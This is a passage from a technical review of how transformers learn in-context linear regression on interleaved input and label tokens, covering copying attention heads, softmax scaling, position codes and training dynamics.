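The copy is exact for any sequence length and needs only four numbers for the position, but the numbers become large. In Garg and colleagues' longest sequences, the last label token is token 80, and its score with its neighbour is $-512{,}000 + 1{,}024{,}000 - 511{,}920 = 80$. A low-precision number format would lose this result to rounding errors.

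The layer can copy a transformed version of the input instead of the raw input. Guo and colleagues study regression problems in which the label is a linear function of some fixed nonlinear transformation of $x_i$. In their full network, the lower layers compute that transformation at the input tokens, and the copying layer then moves the result. They also use heads of this type to gather several earlier tokens into one token, with a separate head for each distance.

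Akyürek and colleagues copy in the same direction. Their operation "mov" copies a range of entries from column $s$ into chosen rows of column $t$, where $t$ cannot be smaller than $s$, and they prove that one transformer layer can do this. The first operation in their gradient step moves $x_1$ into the column of $y_1$. "Mov" copies between one chosen pair of columns, whereas Guo and colleagues' head handles all pairs at once. Akyürek and colleagues' position codes contain a key and query vector for every layer, so $W_K$ and $W_Q$ only have to select the right entries.

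### How large the scores must be for softmax

Von Oswald and colleagues state Proposition 3 for softmax attention as well as linear attention, on the grounds that one-hot scores remain one-hot after the softmax. With the matrices above, this is not true. A score of zero still receives a positive weight, because $e^0 = 1$. If the neighbour has the score $s$ and the other $n-1$ tokens have the score 0, the weight on the neighbour is

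$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + n - 1}.$$

The table gives this weight for the running example, for ten examples and a query, and for Garg and colleagues' longest sequences, in that order.

| Tokens in view | Score 1 | Score 5 | Score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.405 | 0.974 | 0.9998 |
| 21 | 0.120 | 0.881 | 0.9991 |
| 81 | 0.033 | 0.650 | 0.9964 |

With 21 tokens and a score of 1, the neighbour gets only 12 percent of the weight, and each of the others gets 4.4 percent. Even in the running example, copying the labels back in this way would put 0.66 into the first input token instead of 2, and $-0.11$ into the second instead of $-1$. (A blurred copy can still be of some use to the regression step.)

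The remedy is to multiply $W_Q$ by a constant. Akyürek and colleagues do this when they make a token attend to its predecessor. Their keys are one-hot codes and their query vectors are one-hot codes times $N$, where $N$ is "a sufficiently large number". From the formula above, the weight that misses the neighbour is at most $(n-1)e^{-s}$, so keeping it below $\delta$ takes a score of

$$s = \ln\frac{n-1}{\delta}.$$

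For 21 tokens and $\delta = 0.001$, the required score is 9.9. It grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, so for a million tokens it is only 20.7.

The same reasoning covers any head that copies with softmax, whatever its position code. Suppose that the score of the wanted token is at least $\Delta$ above every other score in view, and that no entry of a value vector is larger than $M$ in size. Multiply all scores by

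$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\Delta} \ln \frac{2nM}{\varepsilon}.$$

The total attention weight on the wrong tokens is then at most $n e^{-\lambda\Delta} = \varepsilon/(2M)$. Moving this weight between values changes each output entry by at most $2M$ times the amount moved, so the copy is accurate to within $\varepsilon$. One head is enough, and its parameters grow only logarithmically with the sequence length $n$ and with $1/\varepsilon$. If the network has fixed depth and its parameters grow no faster than a power of $n$, numbers with $O(\log n)$ bits keep the rounding error below an inverse power of $n$.

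A label token can also attend to the most recent input token, rather than to an exact position, if each token carries a marker for its type and a number for its position. For example, let the score of token $\ell$ be $5\ell$, minus 15 if it is a label token. The input token just before a label token then scores 10 more than the label token itself, and 10 more than the previous input token. All other tokens score lower still, so less than 0.0001 of the attention weight goes to tokens other than the intended input.

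One-hot codes add as many coordinates to each token as there are positions. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses binary codes instead. The paper studies how a language model can carry out several tasks at once when the examples in its context come from different tasks, and its construction includes a head that copies a computed result forward to the label token. Each position is written as a string of $+1$s and $-1$s, and five digits are enough for 21 tokens. A code's score is 5 with itself and at most 3 with any other code, because each digit that differs lowers the score by 2. Without scaling, the wanted token gets a weight of at least 0.53. Multiplying the scores by 5 raises this to 0.9998.

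A single matrix can shift every one-hot position code by one place, but in general no matrix turns the binary code of each position into that of the position before it. Xiong and colleagues therefore give each token two binary codes, one for its own position and one for the position of the token it should attend to.

Softmax causes another problem that scaling does not fix. Its weights always sum to one, so a head must always attend to something. With a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself. A softmax version of the forward copy would therefore add $x_1$ to the token's own input part, giving $2x_1$. Akyürek and colleagues handle such cases by assuming an imaginary extra token that has a score of 0 and adds nothing to the output. When all real tokens have very negative scores, the weight goes to the imaginary one.

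Linear attention avoids these difficulties when the codes are one-hot, because the scores of 1 and 0 are already the right weights. But von Oswald and colleagues could train a working two-layer model only when the first layer used softmax.

### The regression step after the copy

After the forward copy, the running example is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

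The second and fourth columns are the merged pairs, so $\sum_i e_i e_i^\top$ contains the cross term $\sum_i y_i x_i = (2, -1)$, which was missing before the copy.

A second layer can now take the gradient step with the same weights as in the merged format, again with $\eta/N = 1$. The input tokens add nothing to the layer's sum because their label slots are zero. The query token's label slot therefore changes to $-1$, as it did with merged tokens, which gives the correct prediction of 1.

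The leftover input tokens do no harm in this first step, but they do not stay empty. The layer updates them just as it updates the query token, since both consist of an input and a blank label slot. Without a causal mask, the five label slots change from

$$(0,\; 2,\; 0,\; -1,\; 0) \qquad \text{to} \qquad (-2,\; 0,\; 1,\; 0,\; -1).$$

The remaining errors held by the pairs are now both zero, so a second step should change nothing. But the first and third tokens hold $-2$ and $1$, which are the model's predictions for $x_1$ and $x_2$ with the sign reversed. If the second step excludes the query token from the sum, as a stack of such layers also requires in the merged format, it changes the query token's slot to $-1 - (-2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1) = 0$, and the prediction drops from 1 to 0.

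In general, each example now appears twice, once with the error $y_i - w_1 \cdot x_i$ in its label slot and once with $-w_1 \cdot x_i$. The second step therefore gives

$$w_2 = w_1 + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - 2\, w_1 \cdot x_i)\, x_i ,$$

and later steps have the same form. This is gradient descent towards weights whose predictions, when doubled, fit the labels. With a small enough learning rate, the prediction for the query settles at half the least-squares answer, which is 0.5 in the running example. A causal mask changes the numbers, because each input token then holds a prediction based only on the examples before it, but in general those slots still fill up.

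A type marker can exclude the leftover tokens, except in a purely linear layer, because that layer cannot multiply a token's marker by its label slot. Softmax or ReLU attention can use the marker to give every input token a very negative score. An MLP can use the marker to reset unwanted entries between attention layers. In a similar construction by Xiong and colleagues, a flag marks the label tokens and an MLP sets the entries of all other tokens to zero.

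Linear attention can achieve the same with a different layout. The copying layer can write $x_i$ into a separate block of the label token, and the regression layers can take their keys only from this block. The block is empty in all input tokens, so their keys are zero in every step and whatever collects in their label slots has no effect. The query token is excluded for the same reason. This layout requires $d$ additional coordinates.

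In Guo and colleagues' network, every input token serves as a query with its own set of earlier examples, so each one stores its own weight vector, $w_i$, and the labels stay unchanged. To update $w_i$, the layer needs the error $w_i \cdot x_j - y_j$ for every earlier example $j$. Example $j$'s label token supplies $\frac{1}{2} w_i \cdot x_j - y_j$, and its leftover input token supplies the other $\frac{1}{2} w_i \cdot x_j$. A type marker zeroes the relevant part of the query vector at the label tokens, so only the input tokens update.

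Because a ReLU would set negative scores to zero, the layer computes each of these terms as a difference between two heads, $\max(0, z + R) - \max(0, R)$. This equals $z$ if $R is large enough and positive, and zero if $R$ is sufficiently negative. $R$ depends on position, so the two heads keep the earlier examples and exclude the input token's own $x_i$, which has no label yet. A third head adds a penalty on large weights.

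In the running example, one such step with a suitable learning rate takes the query token's weight vector from zero to $(2, -1)$. In the next step, the first example's label token supplies $1 - 2 = -1$ and its leftover input token supplies $1$. For the second example, they supply $0.5$ and $-0.5$. Each pair sums to zero, so without the penalty the weights stay at $(2, -1)$. A final layer then multiplies them by the query to get $1$.

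## Pairing without an exact copy

A transformer can do in-context regression on interleaved tokens even if its first layer doesn't make an exact copy. With a causal mask, a layer that only averages the tokens in view still preserves some information about which input belongs to which label. Xing and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that, with enough examples, a second layer can recover the regression weights from these averages without position codes. The number of examples needed is very large, but position codes greatly reduce it.

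### Averaging the tokens in view

In the theorem, the first layer's key and query matrices are zero and its value matrix is the identity. Every score is then zero, so softmax gives token $k$ a weight of $1/k$ on each of the $k$ tokens it can attend to. With the residual connection, the layer computes

$$e_k \leftarrow e_k + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell \le k} e_\ell .$$

The first token attends only to itself, so $x_1$ doubles. The second token averages $(x_1, 0)$ and $(0, y_1)$, which gives half of each, and then adds its own $y_1$. The third token receives a third of $x_1$, $y_1$ and $x_2$ and adds its own $x_2$, and the fourth receives a quarter of all four quantities and adds its own $y_2$. The first four columns are therefore

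$$\begin{pmatrix} 2x_1 & \tfrac12 x_1 & \tfrac13 x_1 + \tfrac43 x_2 & \tfrac14 x_1 + \tfrac14 x_2 \\ 0 & \tfrac32 y_1 & \tfrac13 y_1 & \tfrac14 y_1 + \tfrac54 y_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the running example, with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and labels $2$ and $-1$, they are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.5 & 0.333 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0 & 1.333 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 3 & 0.667 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The token for $y_2$ now contains some of $x_2$, but the token for $y_1$ contains none, because the mask hides later tokens from it. The second layer uses this difference.

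The second layer is linear attention, so it needs the cross term, which is the sum over all tokens of the label part times the input part. After the averaging, this sum contains every product of a label and an input, matched or not:

$$\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\, y_i x_j .$$

To find the coefficient of a matched product $y_i x_i$, start at token $2i$, the label token of example $i$. It holds $y_i$ with the coefficient $1 + \frac{1}{2i}$ and $x_i$ with the coefficient $\frac{1}{2i}$. Every later token $k$ holds both with the coefficient $\frac1k$. Multiplying and adding gives

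$$c_{ii} = \frac{1}{2i} + \sum_{k=2i}^{2N+1} \frac{1}{k^2} \approx \frac{1}{2i} + \frac{1}{2i} - \frac{1}{2N} = \frac{1}{i} - \frac{1}{2N}.$$

So half of the weight $1/i$ comes from the example's own label token and half from all the tokens after it. Over all examples, the weights sum to $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \cdots + \frac1N$, which grows as $\log N$. Since $y_i x_i = x_i x_i^\top w$, and $x_i x_i^\top$ is the identity on average, the matched products add up to roughly $(\log N)\, w$. The second layer divides by $\log N$ to recover $w$.

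The mismatched products also have sizable coefficients, close to $1/\max(i,j)$. If $j < i$, the token for $y_i$ contains $x_j$ in the same proportion as $x_i$, so $c_{ij} = c_{ii}$. If $j > i$, the two quantities first meet at the token for $x_j$, and $c_{ij}$ is about $1/j$. (The appendix gives slightly different values for some of these coefficients, which does not affect the growth rate.) A label's product with its own input therefore has no larger a coefficient than its product with any earlier input. The method still works because the matched products all have mean $w$ and accumulate, while the mismatched ones have mean zero and partly cancel. The squared coefficients $1/\max(i,j)^2$ sum to about $2\log N$ over all mismatched pairs, so the weighted sum of the mismatched products is typically of order $\sqrt{\log N}$, compared with $\log N$ for the matched products.

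Without a mask, every token receives the same average and all the coefficients are equal. The cross term is then proportional to $(\sum_i y_i)(\sum_j x_j)$. The matched and mismatched parts of this product both grow in proportion to $N$, so adding examples does not help.

Two examples are far too few for the cancellation to work. In the running example, the four columns above give a cross term of $(1.53, 0.70)$, while the true weight vector is $(2, -1)$, so even the sign of the second entry is wrong.

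### How slowly the error falls

Xing and colleagues give the typical error in a single prediction with this averaging method as order $\sqrt{d/\log N}$, which is order $d/\log N$ when squared. For tokens that already contain properly matched pairs, their Theorem 6 gives an expected squared error of order $d/N$. Halving the squared error therefore takes twice as many examples with matched pairs, but averaging requires squaring the number of examples.

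The averaging rate is almost uninformative for the experiments, which use 5 dimensions and 30 examples. To leading order, the variance of the mismatched products gives a squared error of $2d/\log N$, about 2.9 here, while always predicting zero gives 1. The construction would need roughly 22,000 examples to beat that baseline. Scaling its output down by the best constant would bring the error to about 0.75 with 30 examples. By comparison, one gradient step on exact pairs, with $\eta = 1$, has an expected squared error of $(d+1)/N = 0.2$.

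Trained two-layer models without position codes do much better than the construction suggests. With a causal mask, their error drops quickly as the context gets longer. When Xing and colleagues fixed the first layer's key and query matrices at zero and trained everything else, performance changed only slightly. This is good evidence that a trained model can work from plain averages. But the trained second layer must use those averages more effectively than the theorem's linear attention does, since it succeeds with 30 examples.

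The averages also carry information about position. The average at token $k+1$ contains every term of the average at token $k$ plus one more. If the tokens are independent and of equal length, the cosine of the angle between these two averages is $\sqrt{k/(k+1)}$, while for the averages at tokens 1 and 61 it is only 0.13. In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) likewise observed that nearby tokens in causal transformers have more similar vectors than distant tokens, in trained networks and in some randomly initialised ones. They propose that a transformer can reconstruct positions from this pattern.

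A mask is still a poor substitute for position codes. In the experiments of *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), models with a causal mask but no position codes could learn to favor the beginning of the sequence, but not other places. Models with sinusoidal or rotary codes could learn to favor either end. The coefficients in Theorem 2 are similarly biased toward early tokens. With 30 examples, the coefficient $c_{ii}$ of the first example is about 66 times that of the last, although both examples are equally informative about $w$.

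### Codes that the two tokens of a pair share

To show what position codes contribute, Xing and colleagues study a simple design where $x_i$ and $y_i$ share a code that is perpendicular to the codes of all other pairs. The code is $p_i = c\,u_i$, where $u_i$ is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and $c$ is a trainable number. These codes are added directly to the coordinates that hold the input, unlike the codes in the exact copying constructions.

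In Theorem 3, the first layer's scores are dot products of the tokens' input coordinates, multiplied by a constant $\kappa$. At a label token these coordinates contain only the code. Its scores are therefore

$$\kappa c^2 \ \text{ with itself}, \qquad \kappa\,(c^2 + c\, u_i \cdot x_i) \ \text{ with } x_i, \qquad \kappa c\, u_i \cdot x_j \ \text{ with an earlier input } x_j,$$

and zero with earlier label tokens. If $\kappa c^2$ is large and $\kappa c$ is small, softmax splits nearly all the weight evenly between $x_i$ and $y_i$. With the identity as the value matrix, the label token then holds $\frac12 x_i$ and $\frac32 y_i$, plus some leftover code.

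In the running example, the two label tokens become $(0.5, 0, 3)$ and $(0, 0.5, -1.5)$ (omitting the codes). Their cross term is $(1.5, -0.75)$, three quarters of the true weight vector, so the next layer only has to rescale it. The input tokens have empty label slots, so they add nothing to the cross term.

The constants in Theorem 3 do not quite give this result. The theorem sets $\kappa$ to order $\sqrt{\log d/d}$ and $c$ to order $\sqrt{d \log d}$, so $\kappa c$ grows as $\log d$. The score of $x_i$ then depends heavily on one of its own coordinates, and $x_i$ gets nearly all the weight when that coordinate is positive and almost none when it is negative. The proof treats this coordinate's contribution to the score as negligible. A smaller $\kappa$, such as $c^{-3/2}$, makes the argument work.

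Theorem 3 also requires fewer examples than dimensions, because there are only $d$ perpendicular directions for the codes. Theorem 5 removes this restriction with a learned embedding of dimension $m$, much larger than $d$, which has room for up to $m$ perpendicular codes. A large embedding also lets the codes point mostly away from the directions that hold the inputs, so the inputs interfere less with the matching.

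Theorem 4 covers the opposite case, with no embedding and far more examples than dimensions. Many codes must then point in similar directions, and Xing and colleagues conclude that other examples' inputs outweigh $x_i$ at the token for $y_i$. The number of examples needed for this depends on the codes and the score scale. One case in the proof requires many more than $d^2$, and another requires many more than $e^d$.

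However, the proof assumes that no code is longer than $\sqrt d$, which is shorter than the codes in Theorem 3. Without this limit the conclusion does not hold in general, so Theorem 4 shows only that crowded codes need to be long. Multiplying all the codes by a large constant increases the score gap between any two that point in different directions, and softmax can then select the right pair. For example, Guo and colleagues' exact copy distinguishes any number of positions with four numbers.

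Theorem 6 then shows that one layer of linear attention can predict with an expected squared error of order $d/N$ from the tokens that ideal matching would produce, including the leftover codes and input tokens. The error arises because the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ over $N$ examples differs somewhat from the identity. Linear attention matters here because codes large enough to dominate the scores in the first layer would also bias a softmax second layer. A model with softmax in both layers therefore has to balance good matching against good prediction.

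### Errors and attention maps in trained models

Xing and colleagues compared three kinds of position code in a two-layer, one-head model with 64-dimensional embeddings. They trained each model for 500,000 steps, again with 30 examples in 5 dimensions.

| Position code | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4849 |
| One shared code per pair, with a trainable scale | 0.1992 |
| Fully trainable | 0.1877 |

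The shared code has only one trainable number, yet it gives 96 percent of the improvement from fully trainable codes. Nearly all the benefit therefore seems to come from information about which tokens belong together. The remaining difference of about 0.01 is too small to interpret without repeated runs.

These errors are probably averages over all 31 predictions, made after 0 to 30 examples, since the training loss also covers every position. If so, least squares would have an error of about 0.10, because even the best method cannot determine $w$ from fewer than five examples. A single gradient step on exact pairs, with the best learning rate for each context length, would have an error of about 0.37. The trained models with codes do better than that, so they must do more than the regression step in Theorem 6.

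In the attention maps for models without codes, each token in the first layer gives almost the same weight to every token in view, as in Theorem 2. In the second layer, the high weights often fall on label tokens. With trainable codes, the first layer gives almost no weight to label tokens and a high weight to $x_i$. This looks more like copying an input forward into its label token than like the even split in Theorem 3. But the maps come from one prompt in single-head models, so they don't show how consistent these patterns are.

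A further experiment reduced the embedding to 12 dimensions, too few for 30 perpendicular codes. With 30 examples, the average test error was 0.39 (standard deviation 0.19). It fell from 0.68 with 6 examples to 0.23 with 42, still higher than the larger model's 0.1877 with 30. Any good method would show some of this fall, because longer contexts contain a larger share of easy predictions. If the errors are averages over all positions, the least-squares error would fall from 0.43 to 0.07. The experiment supports the claim that a larger embedding helps, but the small model did not break down when examples outnumbered dimensions.

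### Label leaks without a mask

Without a causal mask, position codes cause a different problem. Because $x_i$ and $y_i$ share a code, the token for $x_i$ can attend to the token for $y_i$ as easily as the reverse. Xing and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that the input token then holds $\frac32 x_i$ and $\frac12 y_i$. The model is trained to predict $y_i$ at this token, so it can read the label slot and double it.

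In the experiments, unmasked two-layer models with codes failed at test time, as the one-layer model did, because the test context ended before the label. A two-layer model could in principle pair the earlier inputs with their labels and do regression on them, but copying already brings the training loss close to zero, which leaves almost no training signal for learning this.

With a mask, the training and test tasks are the same, and two-layer models with position codes succeed. Xing and colleagues therefore call the mask crucial, which is true when the loss covers every input. An unmasked model can also learn the task if the loss covers only a query whose label is absent from the context, as in the training used by von Oswald and colleagues. Dong and colleagues also leave the query's label token blank when they analyze linear transformers on interleaved pairs. They find that at certain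 critical points of the loss, where its gradient is zero, the first layer uses position codes to tell inputs from labels and join each pair.

### The cost of trainable codes, and rotary codes

The experiments on interleaved tokens drew fresh prompts throughout training, so the models could not overfit to a fixed set. Xing and colleagues suggested that fully trainable codes might generalise worse from limited data. He and Xing (2025), in *Impact of Positional Encoding*, tested this by training a one-layer softmax model on only 309 fixed prompts. They measured the generalisation gap (error on new prompts minus error on training prompts), averaged over six runs.

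They also tested rotary codes, which are common in language models. A rotary code has no trainable parameters. It rotates each key and query vector by an angle proportional to the token's position, so that the score depends on the distance between two tokens. Trainable codes gave a larger gap than no codes at every context length, and rotary codes usually came close to no codes:

| Examples | No codes | Trainable codes | Rotary codes |
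|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.473 | 1.757 | 1.500 |
| 20 | 0.836 | 0.938 | 0.997 |
| 30 | 0.685 | 0.813 | 0.661 |

He and Xing also derive an upper bound on a measure of the model's capacity to overfit. Trainable codes add to this bound a term that shrinks with more training prompts but not with longer contexts. The experiment is stronger evidence, because a larger upper bound does not prove that the gap itself is larger.

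This experiment used merged tokens, for which position codes are not useful. It therefore measures the harm from position codes without their benefit when inputs and labels are separate. In the interleaved format, rotary codes could in principle support pairing, since a label token only needs to attend one place back. But the attention score must then come from a component that all keys and queries share, because otherwise the attention would vary with the random inputs and labels.

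A fixed relation between the codes of a pair can serve the same purpose as a shared code. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), the task is to look up the label of an item that appeared earlier in the context. Each item has a code $p_i$, and its label has the code $Mp_i$, where $M$ is a rotation that is fixed during training. The query has no code. The model must learn $M$ before it can match labels to items. After training, its first layer attends to the previous position.

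## How a two-layer model learns to copy first

Training may not find the copying weights, even though they exist. To check, Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model on interleaved tokens and tracked which tokens its first layer responded to. The first layer became sensitive to neighbouring tokens shortly before the loss fell. Other studies of interleaved regression also report stages in training, but they track predictions and attention patterns rather than copying.

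### The experiment

The model had two attention layers, no MLPs and no causal mask, and the loss covered only the query's label. If the experiment kept the paper's usual settings, each context held ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs, and each step of the Adam optimiser used 2,048 new tasks.

After training, the loss matched that of one step of gradient descent, not two. The two are easy to tell apart on such data because, with the best learning rates, one step leaves about half the squared error of a model that always predicts zero, and two steps leave about a third. Training took about ten times as long, presumably compared with the models on merged tokens, and the time varied greatly between random seeds. Garg and colleagues had seen similar variation.

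To see what the first layer was doing, von Oswald and colleagues computed the derivative of its output at token $j$ with respect to each token $i$ of the input. This derivative measures how much the output changes after a small change to token $i$. For another token, $i \neq j$, and one head, it is

$$\frac{\partial e_j'}{\partial e_i} = a_{ij}\, P W_V + \text{a term for the change in the attention weights},$$

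where $e_j'$ is the updated token. If the weights depend only on position, changing a token's content leaves them alone and the second term is zero. The size of the derivative then combines how much token $j$ attends to token $i$ with how strongly the layer writes what it finds there. An attention map shows only the former, so it can look like copying even when the head writes almost nothing.

During training, the derivative with respect to the next token, $e_{j+1}$, rose sharply, while the derivatives with respect to the other tokens stayed low. The loss then dropped to the level reached by one step of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues interpret this as the first layer copying and the second layer then performing a regression step, and they call the findings "preliminary".

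The paper mentions softmax only for the first layer, so the second was presumably linear. A linear layer on unmixed interleaved tokens can do no better than predict zero, so the first layer had to change before the drop. The derivative shows that the mixing was specifically between neighbouring tokens. This fits the copying construction well, and plain averaging would have been a poor alternative without a mask.

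But the derivative does not show which coordinates the first layer writes to, or whether the second layer uses them. It is also an average over tokens, so it does not separate input tokens from label tokens. The trained model reaches the same loss as gradient descent, so it must avoid or cancel the false examples that arise when label tokens copy the next input, but the measurements do not show how.

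An ablation would be stronger evidence. For example, one could block the first layer's attention from each input token to its label and check whether the model goes back to predicting zero. Von Oswald and colleagues do not report such a test. They also compare this model with gradient descent only on loss, whereas they compared the one-layer model on predictions and weights as well.

### Why the first layer can change before the loss does

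The rise in sensitivity before the drop in loss suggests that the model learns to copy first and to regress afterwards. But the same order would appear if the two layers developed together. Let $a$ be the strength of the copy in the first layer and $b$ the strength of the regression step in the second, both equal to 1 in the finished model. The prediction is then $ab$ times that of the gradient step. In the running example the gradient step predicts the right answer, 1, so the loss and its gradient with respect to $a$ are

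$$L = (1 - ab)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -2b\,(1 - ab).$$

The gradient with respect to $b$ is the same with $a$ and $b$ exchanged. If the two strengths grow at the same pace, the values are:

| $a = b$ | Loss | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9998 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.980 | 0.198 |
| 0.3 | 0.828 | 0.546 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.750 |

While both strengths grow tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, the loss falls by only 2 percent because it depends on their product $ab$, which is still just 0.01. The first layer's sensitivity is proportional to $a$, so it would show the growth clearly.

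The same calculation may explain the slow start. Each layer's gradient is proportional to the strength of the other layer, so each changes slowly while the other is weak. Copying helps only once the second layer uses the copied information, and that layer's regression step doesn't help until tokens contain input-label pairs. Von Oswald and colleagues started from very small weights, which would make this problem worse.

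This would also explain the variation between seeds. If $a$ and $b$ start with opposite signs and nearly equal sizes, their product has the wrong sign, and training shrinks both towards zero before they can grow in the same direction. The closer they come to zero, the longer the loss stays flat.

This explanation still needs testing. A real layer has many weights, and Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, which partly makes up for small gradients. This doesn't help when the gradient is smaller than the noise from sampling tasks, or so small that the constant in the denominator of Adam's formula dominates. One test is to fix the first layer at the constructed copying weights and train only the second, then do the reverse. If the explanation is right, both runs should avoid most of the delay.

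### Linear attention in the first layer

Von Oswald and colleagues could not train the two-layer model with linear attention in both layers, so they used softmax in the first. They attribute the difference to softmax's stronger bias towards copying. When the position codes are one-hot, linear attention can represent the copy exactly, so in that case the problem must be in training.

The problem of small gradients would be worse with linear attention, because the strength of a copy would be the product of the attention scores and the values that the layer writes. Both start near zero, so the first layer would initially move almost nothing between tokens. Softmax attention gives every token some weight even when all the scores are zero, so the first layer can pass on an average of the context as soon as its values grow.

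Even without a mask, this average is slightly useful. For standard normal inputs, the second layer can use the product $(\sum_i y_i)(\sum_j x_j)$ to lower the expected squared error by a fraction $1/(d+2)$, or about 8 percent in ten dimensions. This small gain gives the second layer something to learn from before the first layer learns to attend to the right neighbour. Whether this accounts for the failure of linear attention is also untested.

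The position codes may be part of the problem. Von Oswald and colleagues describe them as "standard positional encodings of size 20". If these were the usual sine and cosine codes, they had ten frequencies, the fastest repeating about every 6.3 tokens, so neighbouring positions had very similar codes. A fixed rotation can shift such a code by one place, but the wanted token then scores 10 and the tokens on either side score 9.45.

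Linear attention would use these scores as weights and copy all three tokens almost equally. It could separate them only by combining the waves with large positive and negative coefficients. With softmax, the model can multiply the scores by 10, which gives each of the two unwanted tokens about 0.4 percent of the wanted token's weight.

Linear attention has learned to pair tokens in at least one regression setting. Dong and colleagues trained linear transformers on interleaved input-label pairs with one-hot position codes. The learned position weights formed a separate 2-by-2 block for each pair, so each token attended within its own pair, as their theory predicted. However, two restrictions made pairing easier to learn. Inputs, labels and positions could not mix in the attention scores, and the position scores were a single trainable matrix. Von Oswald and colleagues' model had to build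 those scores from separate key and query matrices.

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) trained a single attention layer to copy. In their sequences of random symbols, the correct output at each position was the symbol before it (for the first position, the last symbol in the sequence). They described the layer's attention as a weighted mixture of two patterns, one that attends to every token equally and one that attends only to the previous token. They worked out which mixture is most probable given the training data, and checked the theory against networks trained with Adam.

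With softmax, attention stayed uniform up to about 300 training sequences, when the copying pattern abruptly replaced it. Linear attention went through more stages. At 20 sequences the layer contributed nothing, at 100 it attended to every token equally, at 300 the copying pattern began to appear, and at 800 the pattern was sharp.

Linear attention can therefore learn to copy when copying is the task. This supports the idea that von Oswald and colleagues' model had trouble because it had to learn copying together with a second step. It also fits the explanation based on position codes, since the theory assumes nearly perpendicular codes. The stages also describe models trained on different amounts of data, not one model at different times. Two linear layers can sometimes be trained together, however. Lavie and colleagues cite another analysis in which a simplified two-layer linear transformer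 learns to copy as part of an induction head, in two stages whose durations grow with the sequence length and with its square.

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) gives related evidence from models that predict the next state of a linear system. A softmax first layer strongly copied the previous token. A mesa first layer, which solves a least-squares problem over earlier tokens, also copied it, but less strongly and less clearly.

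### Stages in larger regression models

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed a more standard transformer through training on interleaved regression. It had two layers with four heads each, MLPs, a causal mask and 51,717 parameters. Each context held eight pairs with four-dimensional inputs and noisy labels, and training ran for 500,000 steps. They divided training into stages at the points where their estimate of the local learning coefficient levelled off. This coefficient is a measure of model complexity based on how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their current values.

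In the first stage, which lasted 1,000 steps, the model learned to predict values close to zero regardless of the context, which is the best prediction it can make without pairing inputs with their labels. In the second stage, up to step 40,000, it learned to use the context. It improved on early examples first and temporarily got worse on later ones. In the third and fourth stages, up to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on unusually large inputs. The model showed no significant changes after that.

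Several heads also developed fixed attention patterns that hardly depended on the tokens' content. At label tokens, one first-layer head attended to the previous token, which holds the matching input. A head needs this pattern to copy each input forward to its label. Other heads attended more generally to earlier inputs or earlier labels.

Hoogland and colleagues measured where the heads attended, but not what they output or how removing them would affect the predictions, so they did not measure copying itself. The timing also doesn't suggest that a sharp copy comes first, because the model began to use the context in the first half of the second stage, while the concentrated attention patterns appeared near the end of that stage. Blurred pairing could have been enough until then, as in Xing and colleagues' models, which did regression with a first layer that only averaged the tokens in view.

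Unlike the copying constructions, the trained model also did not keep inputs and labels in separate coordinates. Its embedding increasingly placed both in the same four-dimensional space. The fifth dimension, which could have kept the label apart, explained only 2.9 percent of the variance after the embedding, compared with about 24 percent for each of the other four. The network had 64 dimensions, so the first layer could still have written its copies in other dimensions.

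The order was clearer in a two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues trained for comparison. Heads that attend to the previous token formed mainly between steps 6,500 and 8,500. Between steps 8,500 and 17,000, the second-layer heads that complete the induction circuit formed and in-context learning improved. But the weights of the two groups of heads had begun to align before step 6,500, when their attention patterns had barely changed, so the second layer was apparently already changing while the first learned to copy.

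*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* examines a later change in two-layer models with 2.65 million parameters, trained on a fixed set of $M$ weight vectors. For intermediate values of $M$, the models first behaved like ridge regression, a form of least squares that favours small weights and works for new weight vectors. They then shifted towards a method that works only for the training vectors. Models trained on 128 or fewer vectors had memorised the set by the end of training, while those trained on 362 or more stayed close to ridge regression.

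The study measures predictions and model complexity but not copying, so the change from one method to the other gives little evidence of when copying appears. Ridge regression and the memorising method both need each input together with its label. The memorising method uses them to compute the errors $(y_j - t_m \cdot x_j)^2$ for every stored weight vector $t_m$, except when $M = 1$, where the model can ignore the context. The model could therefore keep the same copying layer and change only what comes after it, but these measurements can't show whether it does.

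### Plateaus with other causes

A plateau is a long flat stretch in the loss followed by a sudden drop. Plateaus occur even when there is nothing to copy, so a plateau isn't necessarily the time a model needs to discover copying. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a one-layer linear model on merged tokens, the loss with some seeds barely moved for a long time, then dropped to the level of gradient descent. Adding a second head made training fast and reliable. *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (2024) also cites a proof that a one-layer transformer goes through a plateau when it learns linear regression in context.

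Small gradients can arise even with one layer, because the regression step is itself a product of scores and values. A second head may help because it is less likely that both heads start badly. The tenfold difference in training time suggests that copying adds a lot, but the models compared also differed in depth and use of softmax. Finding out how much of a plateau comes from copying would require comparing merged and interleaved training with the same architecture and many seeds.

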